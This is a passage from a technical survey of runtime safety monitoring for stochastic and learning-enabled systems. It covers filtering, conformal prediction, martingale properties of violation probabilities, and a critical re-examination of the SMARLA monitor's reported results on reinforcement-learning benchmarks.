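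Open choices also make the calculation harder, because the monitor has to track a separate belief for each way the choices could have gone. Junges and colleagues construct a model with 2n + 1 states that requires 2ⁿ beliefs, so 41 states can require more than a million. Deleting unlikely states from a belief isn't safe, since a later reading may be possible only in one of them.

As an alternative, they copy the model once for each observation so far, send every path that disagrees with the observations back to the start, and calculate the highest probability of reaching the bad outcome. The computation time grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the number of observations. They tested both methods on 50 simulated runs per benchmark, with a limit of one second per observation. On an airport model with about 20,000 states, filtering never reached the hundredth observation, while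 the alternative reached it in all 50 runs and took 0.09 seconds on average to process it. On a model of robots with limited batteries, both methods were fast. The number of states did not reliably predict difficulty. On a model with 2,161 states, filtering reached the hundredth observation in only 1 of 50 runs.

Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, do most of the computation before the run. They tested their method on two simulated water tanks that must neither overflow nor run dry. For each of 51,005 combinations of water levels and control commands, they calculated the worst-case chance of staying safe for ten steps, which took about 24 hours on a large server. During a run, the monitor only has to estimate the probability of each state from the noisy level readings and average the stored values, weighted by those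 probabilities.

The monitor that used the whole belief distinguished safe moments from unsafe ones better than a monitor that used only the average water level in the belief, and nearly as well as one given the true levels. In one run that ended with an overflow at step 42, the estimated chance of staying safe began to fall around step 30.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, on average, their monitor does not overstate safety if two assumptions hold. The model must never make a state look safer than it is, and the filter's probabilities must match how often the system is actually in each state. They could not prove the first assumption for their own model because they estimated its sensor errors from simulations, but their tests supported both assumptions.

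Every filter depends on its sensor model in this way. In the airport example, the sensor never reports "left" for a vehicle that is still on the right when the plane is about to land. If a real camera occasionally made that mistake, the filter would assign zero probability to the vehicle's true position, and the calculated risk could be far too low.

The future can be uncertain even when the current state is known exactly. In *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Linear Stochastic Systems and Applications to Geofence Enforcement*, Yoon, Chou and colleagues treat a drone's position and speed as known and ask whether it will leave its geofence, the area in which it may fly. They predict its motion with Newton's laws plus a correction fitted to recent prediction errors. They treat the remaining influences, including gusts of wind, as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution.

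Yoon and colleagues also deal with unknown choices in the opposite way from Junges and colleagues. They assume the best choices, so their monitor checks whether any sequence of accelerations would keep the drone inside with a high enough probability. An alarm therefore means that even a perfect autopilot might fail. The monitor works without any information about the real autopilot, which may be a trade secret or a neural network. But they acknowledge that it can miss a violation if the autopilot could turn back and doesn't.

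The probability also has a different meaning here, since it refers to the drone's position at one future time. A drone that leaves the area and returns before then counts as safe. To cover the time in between, Yoon and colleagues ran 30 monitors in parallel, predicting between 0.4 and 12 seconds ahead. They drew 250 random boundaries over the recording of a real test flight, and report that the monitors missed fewer than 1% of the crossings, with a false positive rate below 0.3%. The low miss rate is more impressive because the monitors assume that the autopilot will try to respect the boundary, and on this flight it was not trying to. But all the data came from a single flight, and the noise model would be wrong in stronger or more irregular wind.

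### Forecasting the run and allowing for error

A neural network can forecast a system's path without a list of states or a sensor model, but a single forecast doesn't show how far it may be off. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that fills this gap by measuring the errors of earlier forecasts. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, combine it with the margin. Their simpler procedure has five steps:

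1. Collect independent runs of the system. Use some to train the forecaster and keep k others for calibration.
2. Cut each calibration run off at the current time t and let the forecaster predict the rest.
3. Subtract the run's true margin from its predicted margin. A positive result means that the forecast was too optimistic.
4. Choose an acceptable error level δ, such as 5%, sort the k results from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (k + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up. Call it C.
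5. During a new run, calculate the predicted margin and subtract C. If the result is above zero, the monitor clears the run.

With 99 calibration runs and a δ of 5%, C is the 95th smallest result. Suppose C is 0.4 units for the cart. Subtracting C from a predicted margin of 0.6 leaves 0.2, so the monitor clears the run. A predicted margin of 0.3 leaves −0.1, so the monitor can't clear the run, even though the forecast shows no violation.

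The true margin is at least the predicted margin minus C with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This holds if the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, because its error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 errors and has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. The guarantee applies to any forecaster, but a bad one has larger errors, which make C larger and let the monitor clear fewer runs.

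The monitor produces a bound at a level chosen beforehand, whereas a chain or a filter calculates a probability for the current state. If the monitor clears a run at the 5% level, the chance of a violation is at most 5% in the sense of the guarantee. If it doesn't clear the run, the chance could be anything. Lindemann and colleagues suggest searching for the smallest level δ at which the monitor would still clear the run. The result looks like a violation probability, but it is only an approximate upper bound, and the theorem applies to a δ fixed in advance. With k calibration runs, the result also can't fall below 1 / (k + 1), so a monitor with 200 runs can never report less than about 0.5%.

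The guarantee is also an average over all runs. Suppose that 90% of runs are calm and the bound holds in 99% of them, while the other 10% are turbulent and the bound holds in only 59% of those. The average is still 95%, but the monitor is unreliable in the turbulent runs, where reliability matters most. The guarantee also allows up to 5% of all runs to be cleared and then end in a violation. If the monitor clears only one run in ten, up to half of the cleared runs could end in a violation.

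Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter jet during a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. The property required the jet to stay at or above 750 metres for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. They used 1,520 runs for training, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing, with δ set to 5%. The bound on the error held in 96 of the 100 test runs, and none of the runs that the monitor cleared fell below 750 metres.

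In a second experiment, two controllers steered a simulated car through a long left turn. The researchers used 700 runs of each controller for training, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. One property limited how far the car could stray from the middle of its lane. The other required it to return promptly after a smaller deviation and stay there for five seconds. On the first property, the bound held in 95 of the 100 test runs for each controller. On the second, it held in 98 runs for one controller and 92 for the other, and 92 is within the range that chance would produce with 100 runs. In each of the four tests, zero to two runs were cleared and then violated the property.

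Both properties used the same forecaster, so a new limit requires a new C but, unlike with SMARLA, no new training.

A second version of the method puts an error band around every future state and takes the worst margin within the bands. This version shows which part of a requirement is at risk, but it must divide δ among all the steps. For the jet, dividing a δ of 5% among 200 steps leaves 0.025% per step, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The researchers had enough runs for the jet but not for the car.

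In these experiments, the monitor made its forecast at a single step, such as step 230 for the jet. A monitor that forecasts at every step needs a separate C for each, and the 95% then applies to each step separately. Over a long run, the chance that the bound fails at least once can be much higher than 5%.

### When conditions change

Conformal prediction needs a forecaster and held-out runs, and its guarantee fails if new runs come from different conditions. This is a serious limitation because engineers usually collect their data in a simulator or on a test track. Two papers from 2025 relax the assumption that conditions stay the same.

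*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that keeps the guarantee if the change stays below a known limit. One way to measure the change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any event. If this distance is at most ε, the method takes C from a higher position in the ranking, at about 1 − δ + ε instead of 1 − δ. With a δ of 5% and an ε of 3%, C comes from around the 98th percentile. If ε is as large as δ, no position is high enough and the method gives no useful answer.

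They illustrate this with an artificial example, adding noise to a recorded F-16 flight. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration runs and 3.5 feet in the test runs. The ordinary method fell short of the 80% target, while the adjusted one reached it with an ε of 0.142. Even this small change used up most of the 20% allowance, which suggests that the method reaches its limit quickly. The researchers estimated ε by comparing calibration data with test data. An engineer can't do this before the system has run in its new surroundings, so until then the guarantee depends on a guess at ε.

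Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, do without a limit on the change. Their monitor adjusts its error level after every step according to whether the last prediction range contained the true value:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ × (δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target, δₜ is the level in use at step t, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. The error eₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 if inside. With a target of 5% and a γ of 0.02, a miss lowers the level by 0.019, which widens the next range. A hit raises it by 0.001, so 19 hits undo one miss.

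The share of misses approaches the target over time, however conditions change. With these values and a starting level of 5%, it is within 4.9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps and within 0.5 points after 10,000. This guarantee therefore gives a short run almost no protection. Even in a long run, all the misses could fall in the few dangerous moments while the average stays near the target. The monitor also has to check whether each range was right, and for a forecast about the next 20 steps, it can take up to 20 steps to confirm this.

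Wider ranges also lead to more false alarms. To limit these, Lin and colleagues let the monitor add forecasters for new conditions and choose among them during the run. They report that in simulations of race cars avoiding obstacles, this recovered some of the lost alarm precision while the monitor still detected most collisions in time.

Raising an alarm whenever a system's inputs look unlike its training data is simpler than predicting violations, but Lin and colleagues use Cart-Pole to show that it is a poor substitute. They trained a controller under one set of conditions, then changed the gravity and the length and mass of the pole. Many of the new runs looked very unlike the training runs, but the cart often stayed within its 2.4-unit limit and kept the pole upright, so the alarm would have gone off in many runs that were never in danger. The controller performed well with heavier and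 lighter poles, and did worse as gravity increased.

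## How is a verdict related to a probability?

A compliance checker and a violation predictor can monitor the same run for violations of the same property, so their outputs should be consistent. Let u be the prefix observed so far, and let p(u) be the probability that the complete run violates the property, given that it began with u.

### What a verdict implies

The checker outputs "violated" only if every continuation of u violates the property, so p(u) = 1. Likewise, "satisfied" means that p(u) = 0. If the verdict is "undecided", p(u) can be anything from 0 to 1. *Predictive Runtime Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee, 2019) gives an example with three invented systems that have each produced only the event a. A checker would be undecided about the property "b eventually occurs" for all three, but the probability that b will occur is 1 in one system, 0 in another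 and ½ in the third.

These rules apply to the true probability, but an estimate can break them. SMARLA doesn't receive the cart's distance, so it could output 0.3 after the cart has crossed the limit. An engineer can prevent this by running a checker alongside the predictor and overriding the estimate once the verdict is final.

A violation probability p(u) of 0 or 1 doesn't guarantee a verdict. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever and the property is "eventually heads". The chance of n tails in a row is 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so heads comes up with probability 1 and p(u) = 0 from the start. But no finite run of tails settles the verdict, because the tails could still continue forever, even though the probability of that is 0. For the opposite property, "always tails", p(u) is 1 before the first toss, but the checker can't output "violated" until heads appears.

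This gap closes if the run has a fixed length and every continuation the checker allows for has a positive probability. A single compliant continuation then keeps p(u) below 1. For "heads within 20 tosses", p(u) starts at about one in a million rather than zero.

### Why correct estimates do not drift

While the verdict is undecided, p(u) can rise and fall. But if p(u) is a correct estimate for one fixed event, the average of the possible next estimates, weighted by their probabilities, equals the present estimate. Such a sequence is a martingale.

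In the three-state chain for the cart, for example, a cart in the centre with three steps left has a 4.4% chance of crossing the limit. One step later, it is still in the centre with probability 0.9 or at the edge with probability 0.1. Its chance of crossing in the remaining two steps is 2% from the centre and 26% from the edge. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.044, the same as before, because a correct estimate already includes any rise that could be expected.

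A sliding horizon breaks this rule because the event changes at every step. A monitor that always predicts three steps ahead also starts at 4.4%, but its next estimate is 4.4% in the centre or 28.8% at the edge, a probability-weighted average of 6.8%. The average rises because the window now includes a fourth step. An upward drift is therefore normal with a sliding horizon, whereas with a fixed event it means the early estimates were too low.

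The rule also implies that if a monitor correctly estimates the probability of a fixed event and raises an alarm when the estimate reaches 0.5, at least half of the runs with an alarm will end in a violation. If the estimate starts at 0.1, it can reach 0.5 in at most one run in five, because otherwise more than 10% of runs would end in a violation.

### Ruling out continuations with a model

A checker that has only the trace must allow for every continuation, including those the system could never produce. A model of the system can rule some of them out.

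Take car B, which stood still at a green light from step 2 and had to move by step 5. Suppose that the car must release its brake one step before it moves, and that it does so with probability 0.6 at each step. The light stays green, and once the car has started, it keeps moving. In this run, the brake stays on throughout:

| Step | Checker with only the trace | Checker with a model | Probability of a violation |
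|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | undecided | undecided | 0.16 |
| 3 | undecided | undecided | 0.4 |
| 4 | undecided | violated | 1 |
| 5 | violated | violated | 1 |

At step 2, the car can still release the brake in time at step 3 or step 4, and it fails to do so both times with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. At step 4 the brake is still on, so the car can't move at step 5, and the checker with a model reports the violation one step early. This requires only a list of possible moves, without their probabilities.

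*Runtime Verification with Predictive Semantics* (Zhang, Leucker and Dong, 2012) takes this knowledge from the monitored program. According to *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta), an analysis of the code computes which events must come next, and the monitor checks the observed run with those events appended.

Leucker's *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification* lets the engineer choose how detailed the model is, as long as it allows everything the real program can do. A model that allows every sequence of events gives the ordinary three-valued verdict. With an exact model, the verdict before the first event already shows whether all runs of the program satisfy the property. Finding this out is model checking, a method for proving systems correct before they run, and it can take a great deal of computation.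 A looser model takes less. It may delay a verdict, but it can't make one wrong, because whatever is true of all runs in the model is also true of the real ones.

Ferrando and colleagues measured the benefit on a simulated rover that inspects five waypoints in a nuclear waste store and must abort its mission if it finds high radiation. After a high reading, the monitor reported two events before the abort that the rover could no longer complete its mission. The largest gain on the rover, eight events, is less impressive because it was measured against the end of the mission. It concerns the rule that the rover must visit all five waypoints, and the monitor reported success when the rover visited the last one. The three-valued checker of Bauer and colleagues would report success at the same point without a model.

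They also measured running time on artificial models. With 10 states, the predictive part of the monitor took about 0.2 milliseconds per event and preparation took a tenth of a second. With 200 states, these times rose to more than 700 milliseconds and about six and a half minutes. They attribute the slowdown to their implementation, but it is partly inherent in the problem. Tian (2022), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems*, shows that monitoring with a model is in general as hard as model checking.

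The verdict also depends on how accurate the model is. Cimatti and colleagues therefore add a fourth verdict, "out of model", for runs that don't fit the model. Their monitor can also use the model to infer things it doesn't observe. In their main example, bottles on an assembly line receive a red ingredient at one position and a green one at the next, and every bottle at the third position must contain both. In one run, a hidden fault occurs at state 4. With a model of the line, the monitor reports a violation at state 6, because a bottle that misses an ingredient never gets it later. Without the model, it reports the violation at state 10, when the bottle has reached the third position.

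This run came from a model checker's search for an early verdict, so it doesn't show how common such gains are. A test on 500 random runs of 50 states each gives a better idea. It used monitors for 55 common types of rule, built under the assumption that one event, s, could start at most twice. Fifteen monitors reached some verdicts earlier than they would have without the assumption, but only five did so in more than 50 of the 500 runs.

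The assumption also made verdicts possible for eight rules that otherwise never get one. "Whenever the light is green, the car eventually moves" is a rule of this type. If the car can start only twice and has already started twice and stopped, the next green light makes a violation certain.

*General Anticipatory Runtime Verification* (Hipler, Kallwies and colleagues) uses "anticipation" to mean giving a verdict as soon as it is inevitable. A violation is inevitable when nothing in the model can prevent it, so the warning helps only if something outside the model can intervene. In the factory, a separate process could take the faulty bottle off the belt. If the model included that process, the verdict would stay undecided until the process could no longer remove the bottle.

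### Weighing continuations by probability

To give a warning while a violation is still avoidable, a monitor has to weigh the remaining continuations by their probabilities. For the cart this was simple, because the violation was itself a state of the Markov chain. The green-light rule is harder, because whether a stationary car breaks it depends on how long the car has been standing there. The automaton for the rule keeps track of this with its countdown. The product construction runs the automaton in step with the probabilistic model:

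1. Combine each state of the system with each state of the automaton into a pair, such as "brake on, countdown 2".
2. Let the system move according to its probabilities. After each move, the automaton takes the one step that its table gives for the new observation.
3. Merge all pairs in which the automaton has reached its violation state into a single state.
4. Calculate the probability of reaching that state, in the same way as for the cart.

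The automaton is deterministic, so each move between pairs has the same probability as the system's own move. At steps 2, 3 and 4, car B is in the same physical state, standing at a green light with the brake on. The pairs differ because the countdown is at 3, 2 and 1, so the probability rises from 0.16 to 0.4 and then to 1.

Rules such as "the car eventually moves" have no violation state. But with probability 1, a run of a finite Markov chain ends up in a group of states that it never leaves, and it visits each of them infinitely often. A run that enters such a group in the product satisfies the rule with probability either 1 or 0, depending on the group. The probability of a violation is therefore the probability of entering a group where the rule is satisfied with probability 0.

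### Prevent and its hidden Markov model

Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee's monitor, Prevent, applies the product construction to a model learned from recorded runs. The model can be a hidden Markov model, which is a Markov chain whose states the monitor can't observe directly. Each hidden state has its own probability of producing each observation. As with the cart's chain, Prevent fills a table with probabilities before the run. During the run, it estimates the hidden state from the observations and looks up that state's entry for the remaining horizon. The horizon counts down at each step and resets to its full length when it reaches zero or the predicted event occurs.

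The accuracy of the predicted probability depends on how well the model has learned the system. In a small example, a program simulates a die by tossing a coin, and Prevent predicts whether the roll will be a six. After training on 1,000 runs, an ordinary Markov chain had a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points on a short test run. The hidden Markov model had an error of about 10 points because its training did not separate states that behave differently.

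The first case study uses the dining philosophers, a standard resource-sharing problem. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. Prevent monitored one philosopher and predicted whether it would eat within the horizon. With 3 to 10 philosophers, the mean error was 0.80 to 1.75 steps, while the average estimated wait was about 3 to 9 steps.

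These small errors don't rule out overconfidence, because the error is the actual wait multiplied by one minus the predicted probability of a meal, and the test used only moments that were followed by a meal. A monitor that always predicted a probability of 1 would have an error of zero. In an artificial run in which the philosopher never ate, one version of Prevent still gave an 80% chance of a meal at step 57.

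In the second case study, Prevent monitored the flight control software of a six-rotor drone. Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee added a program that used up processor time, which could cause errors in messages between other programs. The 19-state hidden Markov model was trained on one second of operation with this program running. In the test recording, the program started midway through the flight. The estimated probability of a message error within the next 50 steps peaked at 15%, 46 steps before an error occurred.

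A lead time of 46 steps is useful if an operator would act on a probability of 15%, but one error in one recording can't show whether 15% was the right number. After the peak, the estimate fell although the error was getting closer, because fewer steps remained in the horizon. At some points, Prevent output zero because the recording contained a sequence of events that was absent from the training data and that Prevent couldn't match to any hidden state. An operator would read that zero as "safe", but the correct output would have been Cimatti and colleagues' "out of model".

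### Predictions with a confidence score

Fischer replaces most undecided verdicts with predictions, without learning a model in advance. The system is a finite Markov chain, but the monitor has no information about its size or exact probabilities. The monitor observes each state the run visits and has a lower bound, r, on the probability of any move the system can make. Fischer does not report the probability that the run will satisfy the property, because calculating it would require treating the system as a random draw from all possible chains, whereas engineers design real systems.

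Instead, the monitor picks the chain that makes the observed run most likely. This chain contains only the states and moves seen so far, with their observed frequencies. Fischer proves that the run satisfies the property in this chain with a probability of either 0 or 1, so the monitor can predict "satisfied" or "violated". It stays undecided only if the run has just entered a new state and no final verdict is available.

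Each prediction has a confidence score, which compares two likelihoods. One is the likelihood of the observed run in the chosen chain. The other is its highest likelihood in any chain where the prediction could be wrong. Fischer proves that the first is at least

(1 / (1 − r))ᵐ

times the second. Here m counts how often the run has left the least-visited state in the group of states where it is now circulating. If r is 0.1, the score reaches 100 once m is 44. If r is 0.01, m has to be 459. Without a lower limit the score would always be 1, because the system might have an extremely rare way out of the group.

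Fischer also proves that, with probability 1, the prediction is correct from some point onwards and the score then grows without limit. The monitor can't detect when this point has been reached, and until then a high score can be misleading. After 11 tails from a fair coin, the most likely chain always produces tails. With r = 0.5, the monitor predicts that heads will never come up and gives this prediction a score of 1,024, although its probability is zero. Only about one sequence in 2,000 begins with 11 tails, so such mistakes are rare, but they show that the score isn't a probability.

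Fischer used the monitor on simulated chains to estimate how often a system satisfies a property that no finite prefix can settle. When the groups of states were small, stopping each test run at a score of 100 gave accurate estimates sooner than making all runs the same length, but it did not when the groups were large.

The method gives no early warning for rules that a run breaks at a definite step. Until the cart crosses its limit, every state it has visited is safe, so the most likely chain contains only safe states and every prediction before the crossing is "satisfied".

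### How far apart the two monitors are

The two monitors differ by degree in how they treat the future. A checker with only the trace treats every continuation as possible. A model of the system rules out some continuations, and a predictor assigns probabilities to those that remain. An engineer with a probabilistic model can get predictive verdicts from it by keeping the possible moves and ignoring their probabilities. Adding probabilities to a model that has only possible moves requires data or physical knowledge about how often each move occurs.

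A verdict of "violated" is a claim about one run and is wrong if that run can still comply, whereas a probability of 0.9 is a claim about many similar runs, so the outcome of one run can't prove it wrong. Raising an alarm threshold to 0.99 doesn't make the alarm a verdict, because one alarm in a hundred may still be false. A verdict based on the trace alone also holds for any system, while a probability depends on frequencies that may change when the system's surroundings do.

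A checker with a model can report a violation early only if the violation is already inevitable. On the assembly line, a missed ingredient makes a violation inevitable several states in advance, so the checker can report it then. In the three-state chain, the cart can return to the centre from the edge at any step, so even a checker with a perfect model can't report "violated" before the cart crosses the limit. Any earlier warning has to come from a margin or a probability.

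## Was SMARLA right to leave runtime verification out of its comparison?

SMARLA gives its early warning as a probability. Zolfagharian and colleagues measured how early its alarms came and how often they were false, but did not compare them with a margin alarm on the same runs. How much that matters depends on how SMARLA calculates the probability and what the agents in the tests were doing.

### From reward estimates to a probability

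SMARLA monitors agents that use Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. Such an agent has a neural network that estimates how much future reward each possible next action would lead to. These estimates are called Q-values, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. SMARLA needs only the Q-values from the agent, so it could in principle monitor one that works from camera images, though none of the tested agents did.

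Exact Q-values rarely repeat, so SMARLA groups similar situations into abstract states. It divides each Q-value by a fixed number d and rounds the result up. Two situations belong to the same abstract state if the rounded results match for every action. Suppose d is 0.5 and the agent can move left or right. Q-values of 9.2 and 9.7 give 19 and 20, as do 9.4 and 9.9, so these two situations share an abstract state. Q-values of 9.6 and 9.7 give 20 and 20, so that situation belongs to a different one. On Cart-Pole, with d at 0.11, this reduced 424,962 situations to 1,659 abstract states.

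If d is too large, dangerous and harmless situations end up in the same group, and if it is too small, there are too many groups to learn from. Zolfagharian and colleagues had to search for a good d on each task. Because Q-values depend on the reward scheme, an engineer would have to repeat the search for a new agent.

SMARLA then describes a run as a list of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each abstract state that the run has visited so far. The list doesn't record the order or number of visits. A random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees, uses the list to estimate the probability of a violation. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the training runs and classifies the current run as safe or unsafe. The estimate is the share of trees that classify it as unsafe. At every step, SMARLA updates the list and runs the forest again. The prediction horizon is the rest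 of the run, because the training labels refer to whole runs.

### What the spread of the trees can show

SMARLA can use any of three alarm rules, each with a normal threshold of 50%. The simplest compares the probability itself with the threshold. The other two calculate an interval around it:

p ± 1.96 × σ / √m

Here p is the average output of the trees, σ is the standard deviation of their outputs and m is the number of trees. The upper-bound rule raises an alarm as soon as the top of the interval reaches 50%. The lower-bound rule raises one only when the bottom of the interval is above 50%, so it gives later warnings but fewer false alarms. Zolfagharian and colleagues recommend the upper-bound rule for their tasks because it gives the earliest warning.

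SMARLA interprets the interval as a range that contains the actual violation probability 95% of the time, but the formula doesn't support this. Suppose 45 of 100 trees classify a run as unsafe. The interval then runs from about 35% to 55%, and the upper-bound rule raises an alarm. If 4,500 of 10,000 trees do so, the average is the same, but the interval runs from 44% to 46% and there is no alarm. The extra trees add no information about the cart. The interval only shows how much the average might shift if someone trained more trees on the same runs. If those runs are unrepresentative, all the trees share the same error, and the interval can be narrow but centered on the wrong probability.

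If each tree outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", σ depends only on p. With 100 trees, the upper-bound rule is then the same as a threshold of about 40% on p, and the lower-bound rule is the same as one of about 60%.

The probability may also be wrong because the forest learns from complete runs and then classifies unfinished ones. After ten steps, the list has at most ten entries set to 1, while a complete Cart-Pole run can last 200 steps. The problem was obvious in a variant of SMARLA that counts visits to each abstract state. On the highway task, with d at 0.9 or more, its probability started above 50% and then fell as safe runs went on. Only 222 of the 4,000 training runs had ended in a crash, so a correct first estimate would have been around 6%. The estimate probably started too high because crashes cut runs short, so the first few steps of any run look like a complete run that crashed.

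Zolfagharian and colleagues now reject settings whose probability starts above the alarm threshold. A setting whose probability starts at 40% would pass this test, even though 40% is far too high. They chose random forests partly because an earlier comparison of learning methods had found that random forests produce well-calibrated probabilities, but they do not report any test of SMARLA's calibration.

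### Results on three tasks

Besides Cart-Pole, the study used two other standard tasks. In Mountain-Car, a car whose engine is too weak to climb the hill on its right directly has to roll back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top. Zolfagharian and colleagues counted a run as unsafe if the car crossed the left border. In the highway task, a car drives on a three-lane road among other vehicles for up to 30 steps and earns reward for speed and for keeping to the right-hand lane. This task is harder to predict because other vehicles appear at random and the agent only receives data about those within a certain range.

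Mountain-Car had 2,200 training runs, as Cart-Pole did, and 279 of them were unsafe. The highway task had 4,000. The researchers then tested SMARLA on 1,000 new runs per task. The false alarms in this table are those of the upper-bound rule, and the alarm precision follows from the two counts:

| Task | Violations caught | False alarms | Alarm precision | Precision reported in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
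| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 in 901 safe runs | 90% | 98% |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 2 in 868 safe runs | 99% | 99.8% |
| Highway | 40 of 59 | 46 in 941 safe runs | 47% | 97% |

The calculation assumes that both counts come from the same rule, but they may not. Zolfagharian and colleagues attribute the catches to the upper-bound rule, but the accuracy scores they report with the catches match those of the plain 50% threshold. The discrepancy can only matter on the highway task, because SMARLA caught every violation on the other two. The upper-bound rule raises an alarm whenever the plain threshold does, so it must have caught at least 40 of the 59 crashes. Even if it caught all 59, its alarm precision would be 56%.

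The paper's much higher figure of 97% for the highway must be a weighted average over safe and unsafe runs, since the recall reported with it is also 97%, although SMARLA caught only 68% of the crashes. Of the 914 runs without an alarm, 895 were safe, so "no alarm" was right 98% of the time, while alarms were right 47% of the time. Safe runs made up 94% of the total, so the weighted average is 0.94 × 98% + 0.06 × 47%, or about 95%. An operator deciding whether to believe an alarm needs the 47% figure.

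The remaining difference of two points probably comes from alarms that SMARLA withdrew. The paper scores the monitor separately at each step, and a recall of 97% means about 30 errors in 1,000 runs. If 19 of these were missed crashes, only about 11 false alarms were still active at that step, compared with 46 over the whole test, and a car that brakes at the first alarm would have braked in all 46 of those runs.

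The next table shows how the choice of rule affects false alarms and the average lead time.

| Alarm rule | Cart-Pole | Mountain-Car | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 11 false alarms, 104.5 steps | 2 false alarms, 74.2 steps | 46 false alarms, 3.1 steps |
| Probability | 2 false alarms, 96.5 steps | 1 false alarm, 62.7 steps | 40 false alarms, 2.9 steps |
| Lower bound | 0 false alarms, 83.4 steps | 1 false alarm, 50.8 steps | 38 false alarms, 3.0 steps |

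On Cart-Pole, the warnings come very early under every rule. The upper-bound rule gave at least 67 steps of warning, and switching to the plain probability removed nine of its eleven false alarms while shortening the warning by only eight steps on average. On the highway, the average lead time was about three steps and the shortest was one. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the car can brake or change lanes, which the study did not test.

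Zolfagharian and colleagues compared the rules and thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75% on the same test runs they used to report their results. The figures for the recommended settings may therefore be slightly better than an engineer would get on new runs.

### Which monitors the study excluded

All the monitors in these comparisons are versions of SMARLA. The researchers also tried two other learning methods in place of the random forest, but they did not run any monitor from outside the project. Zolfagharian's doctoral thesis, *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (2024), presents the study again without adding an outside monitor.

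In their discussion of related work, Zolfagharian and colleagues explain how SMARLA differs from each family of existing monitors:

- SelfOracle and DeepGuard raise an alarm when a camera image looks unlike the training images. SelfOracle identified 77% of safety violations up to six seconds in advance, but both tools need images, and the agents in the SMARLA study received measurements such as position and speed.
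- Some monitors observe the inside of a neural network, either its hidden layers or its weights. SMARLA is for engineers who don't have that access.
- Mosaic, which predicts safety problems in AI-controlled machines, first needs a probabilistic model of the system. Building one can be difficult and expensive.
- Shields block unsafe actions and so force the agent to depart from what it has learned. SMARLA only warns and leaves the response to the engineer.
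- Runtime verification tools, represented by the car monitors of Zapridou and colleagues and of Grundt and colleagues, check compliance instead of predicting violations.

The first three reasons are about what a monitor needs in order to run, and a reader can check them against the tasks. For example, an image-based monitor can't process a list of four numbers. The paper excludes runtime verification because of its purpose, stating that the objectives of runtime verification "substantially differ" from SMARLA's. It doesn't discuss whether such a monitor could have run on the three tasks.

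### What a plain checker would have added

The difference in purpose is a good reason to leave out a checker that outputs only verdicts. On Cart-Pole, a checker for the 2.4-unit limit would have reported all 99 violations with no false alarms and a lead time of zero, because the researchers labelled the runs by the same rule. That result would not help readers judge whether SMARLA's warnings are good.

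The two cited tools would also have been awkward to use, because neither traffic pictures nor a safe-distance formula for cruise control applies to a cart with a pole. Zolfagharian and colleagues would have had to write new requirements, and would then have been testing their own monitor more than the published ones.

A checker would also have used information that SMARLA does not use. An engineer may want SMARLA because the agent's surroundings are hard to measure or the danger is hard to express as a formula. A monitor that receives the exact position of a simulated cart would not help then, even if it does well on Cart-Pole.

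That argument is weaker for the tasks in the study, where the state was easy to observe. Zolfagharian and colleagues write that a monitor based on the state would have to handle larger and more complex data. But the state consists of four numbers in Cart-Pole, two in Mountain-Car and 15 in the highway task, while SMARLA's list for Cart-Pole has 1,659 entries.

### Warnings that could have run on the same data

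The three safety rules are a distance limit, a border and the absence of a collision, all simple enough to turn into a margin or a similar number. The monitor of Zapridou and colleagues already reports a margin that can warn of a collision, and the SMARLA paper mentions the logic they used to write their requirements. The stated difference in purpose applies to the verdicts of runtime verification but not to its margins.

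The evaluation also doesn't depend on SMARLA's output being a probability. Zolfagharian and colleagues counted catches and false alarms and measured lead times, which are all defined for any number with a threshold, whether it is a probability or a distance in units. They didn't test calibration, so they evaluated SMARLA's output only as a danger score, and a margin could be evaluated the same way.

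The data needed for the comparison existed. To explain individual predictions, the researchers plotted SMARLA's predicted probability of a safety violation alongside the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle. In one unsafe run, the probability rose between steps 40 and 50, as the pole leaned right and the cart moved right to catch it. In a safe run, the pole also leaned right, but the agent caught it within a much shorter distance and the probability fell again.

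A margin alarm might well have done worse than SMARLA on Cart-Pole. Under the upper-bound rule, SMARLA raised its alarm at step 41 on average, about 105 steps before the violation. If an unsafe cart drifted outwards at a steady speed, it would have been about 0.7 units from the centre by then. To match SMARLA's lead time, a margin alarm would have to go off at 0.7 units, and it would be useless if most safe carts also went that far. This is a rough estimate because real carts don't drift steadily, but checking the recorded positions could have settled the question.

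On Mountain-Car, an alarm based on position alone would probably do even worse, because the car has to roll left to gain momentum even in safe runs. In the unsafe run that Zolfagharian and colleagues describe, the probability rose while the car was still on the right-hand slope, far from the left border but speeding up towards it. A useful rule would have to combine speed and position. An engineer could write one from the physics of the slope, but it would take more thought than writing a subtraction.

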